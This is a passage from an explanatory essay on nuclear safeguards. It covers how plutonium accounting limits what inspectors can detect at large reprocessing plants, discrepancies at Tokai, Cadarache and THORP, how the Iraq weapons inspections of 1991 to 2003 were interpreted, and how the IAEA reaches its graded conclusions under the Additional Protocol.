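The experts recommended a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false alarm probability of no more than 5%. If a state removes the material gradually, the IAEA allows a year from the start of the diversion to detect it. It may also accept longer detection times in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

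Cochran objects that 8 kg is about eight times too high. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimates that even a state with little technical skill could build a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. He also considers a month too long, because the state could make the bomb parts in that time, before diplomatic pressure could stop it.

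### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

The two probabilities determine how large a loss has to be before the accounts will reliably reveal it.

1. If a plant has lost nothing, its MUF varies around zero, roughly in a bell curve. Call the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, σ.
2. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ, which a plant with no loss exceeds only one time in twenty.
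3. If the plant has lost an amount L, its MUF varies around L instead of zero.
4. For the MUF to exceed the threshold 95% of the time, L must be another 1.645σ above it. The smallest such loss is 3.29σ.

In a plant that processes a lot of material, σ is roughly the relative measurement error, δ, multiplied by the throughput, A, which is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stocktakings. The smallest detectable loss, E, is then

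E = 3.29 × δ × A

Bonner, Burr and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, derive the same rule in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (2017), with the factor rounded to 3.3. They acknowledge that large plants cannot make σ small enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability.

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is the standard example. Its design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contains roughly 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. With a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, σ is 75 kg and the formula gives 247 kg. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a figure of 246 kg in 1990, presumably using a slightly different throughput. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, equates this to more than 30 significant quantities.

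Under the formula, the alarm would go off when material unaccounted for (MUF) reached about 123 kg, and a loss of 246 kg would set it off 95% of the time. Lyman describes 246 kg slightly inaccurately, as the amount that would have to go missing before anyone could be 95% certain that the cause was not measurement error.

| Measurement error | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
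|---|---|---|
| 1% | 247 kg | 6% |
| 0.75% | 185 kg | 7% |
| 0.5% | 123 kg | 8% |
| 0.1% | 25 kg | 28% |
| 0.03% | 7 kg | 97% |

*Calculated for 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, one stocktaking a year and a false alarm probability of 5%.*

With a 1% error, an annual account has a 6% chance of raising an alarm when 8 kg of plutonium is missing, only slightly more than the 5% chance when none is. If the probability of such a diversion was 10% beforehand, it is still 9.9% after the account raises no alarm.

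The same percentage error amounts to more plutonium at a larger plant. WAK produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, so the same 1% error would give an E of about 10 kg, close to the goal. To meet the goal, Rokkasho would need an error about 30 times smaller than 1%. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001, as it had been in 1990. In 2006 Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's work on Rokkasho, said that even an error of 0.7% to 0.8% would leave the system far from the goal. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports her statement and gives 2016 as the plant's expected start of commercial operation. In August 2024 the plant's operator postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

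Lyman suggests accepting more false alarms, as people do at airports. This would help little at Rokkasho. To detect a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time from an annual account with a 1% error, inspectors would have to set the threshold so low that they would also get an alarm in 94% of years without a loss. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off, which would lower the detection probability.

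For a time the IAEA used E as its working standard, so its inspectors had to detect only the losses that the measurements could reveal. The revised 1991 criteria no longer mentioned this standard. Lyman notes that some people saw dropping it as a way to strengthen the rules, but that it could also have hidden how poor the accounting was.

### Discrepancies in Japan, France and Britain

A MOX fuel plant at Tokai in Japan began operating in 1988, and its staff soon noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. The operator, PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on an instrument to measure the powder in place, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of this was stuck powder, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that somebody had taken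 a significant quantity.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyse it in a laboratory. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had evidently been in the plant. PNC took more than two years after the disclosure to find this out, and a MUF below 10 kg does not rule out a loss of 8 kg.

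Tokai also held fuel scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, some of it so impure that the best available instrument had an error of 10% to 50%. Even with a 10% error, the smallest detectable loss from 150 kg is about 49 kg by the formula. The IAEA asked PNC to purify the scrap so that samples would be representative, and in 1998 announced a five-year programme to reduce the impure stock.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan announced that, since the plant opened in 1977, staff had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained according to the reactor operators' estimates. This was nearly 3% of all the plutonium that the plant had handled. A few months later Japan revised the gap to 59 kg and explained the rest:

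- 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste.
- 29 kg had decayed into americium.
- 12 kg was in the metal tubes that had held the fuel.

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure and the fuel's original plutonium content was an estimate. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the total, so a persistent measurement error of the usual size could explain it, but so could the theft of seven significant quantities.

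Estimates can also be too low. When a MOX plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. During the clean-out in 2009, workers collected 22 kg, and the French atomic energy authority thought the total might reach 39 kg. Nobody would have looked for plutonium that the operator did not know it had, and Kuperman and colleagues argue that a diversion of several bombs' worth might therefore have gone unnoticed in the accounts.

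A pipe broke at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, and leaked about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The pipe fed one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material. The leak went unnoticed for about eight months. In February 2005, during the leak, the operator, BNFL, described the plant's statistical systems for estimating plutonium as the most advanced in the world.

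Nobody was trying to hide this loss, and it was nearly 24 times the significant quantity. Several of the plant's safety sensors were not working. Accounting staff gave the first warning in March 2005, when they saw that the plant was measuring less material than the reactors had shipped. Confirming the leak took another month. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, had its own access to operating data and the same one-month goal as the IAEA, but apparently did not notice the leak any earlier.

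THORP is therefore evidence both for and against accounting, because the accounts revealed a loss that the safety sensors had missed, but many months too late. An annual account for a plant of Rokkasho's size with a 1% error would have about an 81% chance of detecting a loss of 190 kg, but only after the year had ended.

### Taking stock more often

Dividing the year into shorter periods reduces the throughput in each account and therefore σ. With a 1% error, E is 8 kg when about 243 kg of plutonium passes through between stocktakings, which would take about 12 days at Rokkasho. But a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so operators instead estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Its usefulness depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and Kuperman and colleagues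 report an uncertainty of 6% for one such system at Rokkasho. BNFL and Euratom officials had called the method "fully operational" at THORP in 2001, but after the leak BNFL said that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

Frequent accounts are also better at detecting a sudden loss than a slow one. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly accounts at a hypothetical plant and compared statistical tests, setting the thresholds to give a 5% chance of a false alarm per year.

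| Main source of error | Steady loss of 0.3σ every month | Loss of 3σ in a single month |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the stock | 74% | 81% to 99% |
| Measuring the flow, with errors that persist from month to month | 13% | 76% to 81% |

*Detection probability of the best practical test, where σ is the standard deviation of one monthly account. The ranges reflect whether the loss came early, in the middle or late in the year.*

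Errors in measuring the stock tend to cancel. If staff overestimate the closing stock in March, the opening stock for April is too high by the same amount. But if an instrument reads slightly high on everything that enters the plant, the error recurs every month and looks like a steady theft. In that case, even a test designed with full knowledge of the thief's schedule would have detected only 15% of the slow losses. Earlier research cited by Bonner and colleagues found that if a thief spreads a loss over the year in the way that best suits the thief, one annual account is more likely to detect it than twelve monthly ones. No single test was best in every simulation, but inspectors can combine a test for sudden losses with one for slow losses.

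Operators can also divide a plant into smaller accounting areas, each with its own balance. This helps to locate a discrepancy, but if the same plutonium passes through one area after another, each area still handles the full throughput. An error may also move between areas, as when the undissolved particles at WAK distorted the account of the area where they started and then the next area's account.

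### Seals, cameras and other checks

Defenders of the system reply that accounting was never supposed to detect diversion on its own. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone "always recognized" that the measurements at a plant of Rokkasho's size would be too insensitive to detect the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore added other checks to show that the operator was running the plant as declared. It planned stock checks about every ten days, short-notice visits and random samples. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Twelve of the cameras cover the spent fuel ponds, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals show whether fuel is moving in or out.

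Seals and cameras are the main tools of containment and surveillance, which aims to show whether anybody has opened a container or moved material by an undeclared route. In principle, this overcomes the problem of scale. Somebody who takes 8 kg must remove it from a tank and carry it past a detector, which is no less likely to register it because another 7.5 tonnes went through the plant that year.

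Bonner and colleagues call the detection probability, d, of measures such as cameras and seals "difficult to quantify" and leave it out of their analysis. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. The d of an annual account is well understood, but if the account has only a 6% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, the combined d depends almost entirely on the other measures.

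The IAEA tested its instruments and procedures in detail. Its staff took part in calibrating nearly 100 tanks and watched three complete calibration runs on the most important ones. Before the plant handled any nuclear material, they found a problem in the tank where the plant first accurately measures the dissolved fuel. Metal sheaths were trapping air bubbles, which made the pressure readings wrong, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

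Inspectors also need information that the operator has not influenced. They normally withhold their own measurements until the operator has declared its figures, because an operator who knew the inspectors' results could adjust the declaration to match. They also compare data from neighbouring tanks, since a false record for one tank may not fit the others. But at Rokkasho the IAEA shares a laboratory and many instruments with the Japanese authorities, and takes its samples through the operator's equipment. Most of the systems originally had few or no features to prevent tampering, and adding these later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible.

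According to the team that designed the Rokkasho system, the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman concludes that even the best technical system would probably fail in a state that did not cooperate, which is where the world would most need it. This may go too far, because a refusal to cooperate is a warning that inspectors can report without knowing how much plutonium is missing. But a state could cooperate fully at its declared plants and make plutonium somewhere else, where there are no accounts to check.

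## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a missed weapons programme and weapons that did not exist

Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that worked mainly on enriching uranium. Inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and the IAEA reported no diversion while the secret programme continued elsewhere. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors had found no such weapons, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of them. Governments gave too much weight to inspectors finding nothing before 1991, and too little in 2003.

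### A secret programme beside the inspected sites

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an extensive covert programme in Iraq, parts of which were close to the open research that inspectors were checking. Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium and made major progress towards a bomb design. According to an IAEA summary carried by ReliefWeb, Iraq still faced significant hurdles, and there was no indication that it had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

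The inspectors missed the programme mainly because looking for it was not their job. The IAEA's member states expected it to check that nobody was misusing known, supposedly peaceful facilities. It could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but only if it had reason to suspect nuclear work there, and it needed the state's permission. If the state refused, the IAEA could only turn to the UN Security Council. It had no intelligence service, and its members had not given it the political support or money to look for hidden plants.

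The detection probability d for a hidden plant was therefore close to zero, so the IAEA's null result was hardly any evidence about whether one existed. The finding that no declared material was missing was compatible with a large programme that used other material. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that ensuring a state has no undeclared facilities is probably more important than small improvements at declared ones. This failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

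### Inspectors with wider powers

Security Council resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. Iraq had to declare them, let inspectors verify the declarations, and have the items destroyed under supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

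Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having nuclear or biological programmes. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), inspectors therefore relied on intelligence reports, information from Iraq's suppliers, interviews and searches for documents. In June 1991 Iraqi officials blocked inspectors at two sites and removed prohibited equipment, some of which the IAEA later recovered. In September the IAEA seized documents that revealed the extent of the nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency had largely destroyed, removed or disabled the relevant facilities by the end of 1992, and had taken all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium out of the country by early 1994.

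The biological programme took longer to expose. Iraq had built a factory at Al Hakam in two years and used it to produce more than 27,000 litres of biological agents. From 1991 to 1995 it told UNSCOM that the factory was a civilian plant. UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence of the programme by early 1995, and that July Iraq admitted large-scale production but denied having made weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of weapons documents stored at Kamal's chicken farm and revised its declarations again.

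Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the IAEA when it missed the nuclear programme and later headed UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999. In *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), he told the Security Council that the earlier inspections under resolution 687 had eliminated more weapons of mass destruction than had been destroyed during the Gulf War.

### Weapons destroyed without records

In the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed many weapons without inspectors present. It later said that Kamal had ordered this to remove items that would complicate and prolong UNSCOM's work, and that most of the documents had also been destroyed. UNMOVIC describes establishing the quantities and dates of this destruction as one of UNSCOM's major problems. As a result, inspectors could not account for all the weapons, and two of the largest gaps concerned bombs and anthrax.

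- **Chemical bombs.** In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found a document in a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq later gave it to UNMOVIC. It recorded that the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. If the document was right, 6,500 bombs, with about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, had not been used and might still exist.
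- **Anthrax.** Iraq declared that it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed them all in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction. It had also imported about 650 kg of material for growing bacteria that it left out of its December 2002 declaration. This was enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq had resubmitted an older document without the page that listed the import and had renumbered the remaining pages, so Blix thought that the omission was probably deliberate.

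These figures, like a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF), were differences between two numbers, either of which could be wrong. The 6,500 bombs could be hidden weapons or a mistake in the declaration. The inspectors also could not find about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission said the declaration had relied on approximations. UNMOVIC took the shells seriously because mustard in similar shells was still highly pure after 12 years. It thought warheads filled with nerve agents were less likely to be usable, because Iraqi records described the agent degrading within months.

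### The argument that Iraq still had them

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In June 2002, during this gap, Donald Rumsfeld told reporters at NATO's headquarters that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This was largely fair for Iraq at the time, because governments had satellites and informers but nobody was searching on the ground. It became less fair after inspectors resumed searching on 27 November 2002.

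The case against Iraq had three premises and a conclusion.

1. Iraq had once possessed these weapons.
2. It could not show that it had destroyed them.
3. It had deceived inspectors before.
4. Therefore it still had them.

The premises were broadly true. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, it had little proof of what it had destroyed in 1991, and it had lied for years about its biological programme. But the conclusion follows only if a state that had destroyed its weapons would be able and willing to prove it.

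### What Blix and ElBaradei reported

By 14 February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reported that inspectors had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He said of the 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not exclude the possibility.

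Some inspections tested specific claims by governments. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, described the results to the UN Security Council on 7 March (*4714th meeting*, 2003).

| Claim | What inspectors did | Result by 7 March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium | Examined designs, purchase records and samples, and interviewed staff | The tubes were probably for conventional rockets |
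| Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger | Compared the documents with real letters from Niger's government | The documents were not authentic |
| Trucks carried mobile biological factories | Inspected several declared and undeclared sites | Food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but nothing prohibited |
| Iraq had underground weapons facilities | Examined buildings and used ground-penetrating radar | None found |

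These checks are more informative than the total number of inspections because many of the leads came from governments that were confident the weapons existed. If those governments had good information, d should have been higher at the places they named than at places the inspectors chose themselves. One tip led to a scientist's home containing documents on enriching uranium with lasers, but the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) found that the documents referred only to activities or sites the agency already knew about.

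The four results differ in strength. For the tubes and the Niger documents, the IAEA found another explanation that fitted the evidence. For the trucks and underground sites, inspectors found nothing. UNMOVIC cautioned that Iraq could have dismantled such facilities before the inspections, and that inspectors could have missed a hidden entrance.

ElBaradei went further than Blix and reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Both teams of inspectors had the same access but were looking for different things. A nuclear programme needs large facilities and specialised equipment, and it can leave radioactive traces in air and water. By 1998 the IAEA was also confident that it had accounted for every significant part of the old programme. Chemical and biological weapons can be made in smaller plants that resemble civilian ones, and UNMOVIC had inherited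 many open questions about the old stocks.

Inspectors did establish several violations. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. Iraq had also rebuilt prohibited equipment for making large missile motors after UNSCOM destroyed it, and had imported 380 rocket engines in breach of resolution 687. The same resolution prohibited the attempt to buy the aluminium tubes, even if they were for conventional rockets. But Iraq had declared the missile, the rebuilt equipment and the engines, so these findings give little evidence that inspectors would have found something Iraq was hiding.

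Blix told the Council that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The United Nations withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,000 people, to find the weapons. Its final report, which the American official Charles Duelfer published in 2004, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group found no credible signs that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons.

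The group's finding was also a null result, but its d for a large stockpile was much higher than UNMOVIC's. The government that might have hidden the weapons had fallen, and the searchers could go almost anywhere and question captured officials who no longer needed to fear Saddam Hussein. Small remnants are harder to rule out. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, many of them corroded and all made before 1991. Some old weapons had therefore been missing, as the accounts had indicated, but they did not amount to a usable stockpile or an active programme.

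The report also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had such weapons. Iraq could therefore have had a reason to look as if it had weapons when it did not.

### Where the inference failed

The second premise was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A state's failure to prove that its weapons are gone is strong evidence that it still has them only if a state that had destroyed its weapons would probably have proved it.

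Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq still has the weapons. If it does, it will certainly fail to prove that it destroyed them. If it destroyed them and kept good records, it might fail only one time in ten, so a failure would raise the observer's estimate to 91%. But if it destroyed them secretly along with the paperwork, it might fail eight times in ten, and a failure would raise the estimate only to 56%. These numbers are illustrative, but the second case is closer to what inspectors already knew about 1991. If a search with d = 50% then found nothing, the estimate would fall from 91% to 83% in the first case, or from 56% to 38% in the second.

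The third premise had a similar weakness. Past deceit does make present deceit more likely, but Iraq's lies were not a reliable sign that it still had the weapons. It seems to have destroyed its biological weapons by about 1992 but kept denying the whole programme until 1995.

Some arguments also slid from "unaccounted for" to "in Iraq's possession", although Blix had explicitly warned against this.

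People who believed the weapons existed had serious reasons. The IAEA had been wrong before 1991, and UNSCOM had needed four years to expose Al Hakam despite its wide powers. Iraq was still behaving as if it had something to hide. By late January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and all had refused to speak unless an Iraqi official was present or the interview took place at Iraq's monitoring office. Iraq sometimes sent as many as five officials with each inspector. Many intelligence agencies were convinced that the weapons existed, and inspectors could not see everything the agencies knew. According to the United Nations summary of the March meeting, some Council members also argued that Iraq had cooperated only under the threat of force. If they were right, Iraq might have stopped cooperating once the threat was lifted.

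A defender can add that missing a weapon could do more harm than a false alarm. This is a reason to act at a lower probability, and someone who thought there was a 38% chance of hidden anthrax might reasonably have wanted to do a lot about it. But the greater harm does not make the weapon more likely to exist. The false alarm also led to a war, while a few more months of inspections would have done little harm and could have moved the estimate further.

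### Who had to prove what

The Security Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraqi officials asked for the benefit of the doubt that an accused person gets in court. Blix said, "Presumptions do not solve the problem," and refused to presume either that the weapons existed or that they did not.

There were good reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq. It had the archives and the people who had done the work, so it could answer questions far more easily than inspectors could. If inspectors had carried the burden, Iraq would have gained by destroying evidence and saying as little as possible.

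A burden of proof determines who loses if a question stays open, but it does not make either answer more probable. Iraq's failure to meet its burden could justify keeping sanctions and inspectors in place, and some governments argued that the failure itself breached the resolutions. Neither claim required the weapons to exist, but the public case for war mostly depended on their existence.

### Evidence from a party without records

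An honest government that had destroyed both its weapons and its records would have struggled to prove this, but could have offered other evidence.

Witnesses were probably the best source. In February 2003 Iraq supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. If inspectors question such people separately and without warning, and their accounts agree on details they had no chance to rehearse, that is good evidence that the destruction took place. But the interviews had to be free of pressure, because a witness who would be punished for revealing hidden weapons will deny them whether or not they exist. By 7 March only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had accepted its terms.

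Defectors are under less pressure from their government. Kamal told UN inspectors in August 1995 that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's banned weapons, according to interview notes that became public in early 2003. His claim was largely correct, but Iraq blamed him for hiding the biological programme, and his word alone could not prove that the weapons were gone.

Physical remains can help too. In early 2003 Iraq dug up a disposal site that had earlier been too dangerous to investigate fully, and recovered eight complete bombs and some fragments. Counting these could show roughly how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, but inspectors also needed to know how many it had made. Liquids are harder to measure, and UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could determine how much anthrax had been poured into the ground years earlier.

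Records held by others are harder to fake. Blix suggested looking for budgets, letters of credit and shipping documents. UNSCOM had asked Iraq's main suppliers about munitions they had sold, but the suppliers did not provide the information. Employment histories could also show that former weapons scientists now did other work.

Iraq said that it had moved 32 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons, from sealed storage to industry, mainly to cement plants for quarrying. The IAEA examined documents and visited the sites, but it had no technical way to measure how much had been used up in quarry blasting. Although it found no sign that Iraq was lying, it thought it might never reach a final conclusion.

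When inspectors cannot account for past losses, they can watch for the activities a hidden stock would be used for. The resolutions required monitoring to continue after disarmament, and UNMOVIC thought this could partly compensate for questions that had no satisfactory answer. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons on its own initiative, then persuaded the world it had done so by cooperating fully with the IAEA for two years. Iraq would have found this harder because of its earlier lies, even if it had tried.

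A reputation for deceit weakens a null result because it raises the prior probability p that something is hidden and lowers d, since a practised deceiver is harder to catch. It also makes the party's own denials almost worthless as evidence. The denials are not evidence of guilt, however, because a habitual liar will deny having weapons whether or not it has them.

Observers can lower d too far. If they explain every failed search by supposing that the weapons are on other trucks or deeper underground, they have set d to zero, and no inspection could change their minds. To avoid this, they can estimate before a search how likely it is to succeed if the weapons exist, and keep that estimate if the search fails.

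## How the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity

The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme while checking the material Iraq had declared. It now concludes that, in some states, all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which implies that these states are not hiding any. It calls this the broader conclusion. Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they compare many kinds of information about it and judge whether the information is consistent.

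### North Korea's samples

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon with cloths and sampled the plutonium and the waste, and laboratories abroad analysed what they collected.

Reprocessing removes the americium that forms as plutonium decays, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. The samples from Yongbyon had different ages, which pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also had different isotopic compositions, although they should have come from the same fuel.

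The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium North Korea had kept back, because surface traces do not reveal the original quantity. American satellite images showed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste that might have revealed the amount. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council.

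### South Africa's records

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and soon declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, without mentioning that it had recently removed this uranium from nuclear weapons. The IAEA's first checks found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them, and he offered inspectors access to every place connected with the programme. The earlier finding was consistent with this disclosure because it concerned the amount of material, not its past use.

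Inspectors now wanted to know whether South Africa had kept any bomb material, so they had to work out how much it had ever made. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium-235 that went in with the amounts in the product and the waste. The amounts did not balance at first, but after further work the inspectors concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. They also examined the dismantling records, interviewed staff and watched workers disable the shafts that the country had dug in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test.

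In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had not ended. It also planned to keep visiting at South Africa's invitation. South Africa had destroyed many documents about the design of its bombs, but it had kept the production records, and its staff could talk freely. Inspectors in Iraq had neither advantage. Even so, the IAEA did not draw the broader conclusion for South Africa until 2010.

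### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that states can choose to adopt in addition to a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site |
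| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities, and elsewhere only through a special inspection | Also any place on a nuclear site, many other declared locations and, to take samples, other places that the IAEA names |

The wider declaration gives inspectors more statements to check against one another and against satellite images and trade records. It can also lead a state to disclose secret work without a search. After South Korea's protocol took effect in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

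Inspectors' access is limited. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They are not allowed to routinely check everything the state declares, and the state can shield commercial secrets. If it cannot let them into a place they have named, it may offer them a neighbouring one.

The IAEA began using environmental sampling routinely in the mid-1990s, and the Additional Protocol lets inspectors do it in more places. Uranium plants release particles too small to see, and some remain after careful cleaning. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle from it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle containing 60% must have come from an enrichment plant.

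Enriched uranium found in a sample may have come from a plant in another country. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran, which said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. Two years later the IAEA judged that the evidence supported this explanation for most of the particles. Sampling can therefore have a high detection probability for enriched uranium and still raise false alarms about who enriched it. Inspectors also have to know where to sample. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, or about five per state, and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

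### Analysis of the state as a whole

The IAEA decides where to look by studying how each state could get material for a bomb. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current procedure for states that already have the broader conclusion.

1. A group of IAEA staff lists the possible paths. A state could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant or build a hidden one.
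2. The group estimates how long each path would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to define a model hidden plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity.
3. Each path gets a coverage goal, which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material. Paths of two years or less count as near term, and those of five years or more as long term.
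4. The group sets targets for detecting the steps on each path, and chooses the inspections and analysis that should meet them.

To find hidden steps, the IAEA relies mainly on the protocol's short-notice visits and on analysts at headquarters who study the state's declarations and other information. By mid-2025 it had applied the procedure to 45 states. The expected number of inspections and other visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

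### The graded conclusions

The IAEA publishes a statement of its findings each year, and the wording depends on what it was able to check. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the statement for 2025, gives most of the figures below.

| Situation | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" (the broader conclusion) | 75 |
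| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| No Additional Protocol in force | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
| Iran | The same, but only for material at undamaged facilities | 1 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| The five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |
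| Small-quantities protocol with the old text | None | 11 |

These add up to 190 states, and 179 of them received some conclusion. Three other members of the treaty had no safeguards agreement in force and received no conclusion.

The IAEA has completed a search for undeclared activity in the states in the first row, but not in the 63 and 32 states in the next two. It makes no claim about undeclared material in those states and does not suggest that they are hiding anything.

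In the last row, the agency does not interpret a null result at all. Small-quantities protocols are for states with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the old text of these protocols suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify. The number of states with the old text fell from 15 in 2024 to 11 in 2025 because four adopted a newer one.

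States can also lose the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. In a statement to the Board, the EU regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw that conclusion for Ukraine, where war has disrupted inspections.

### How much rests on judgement

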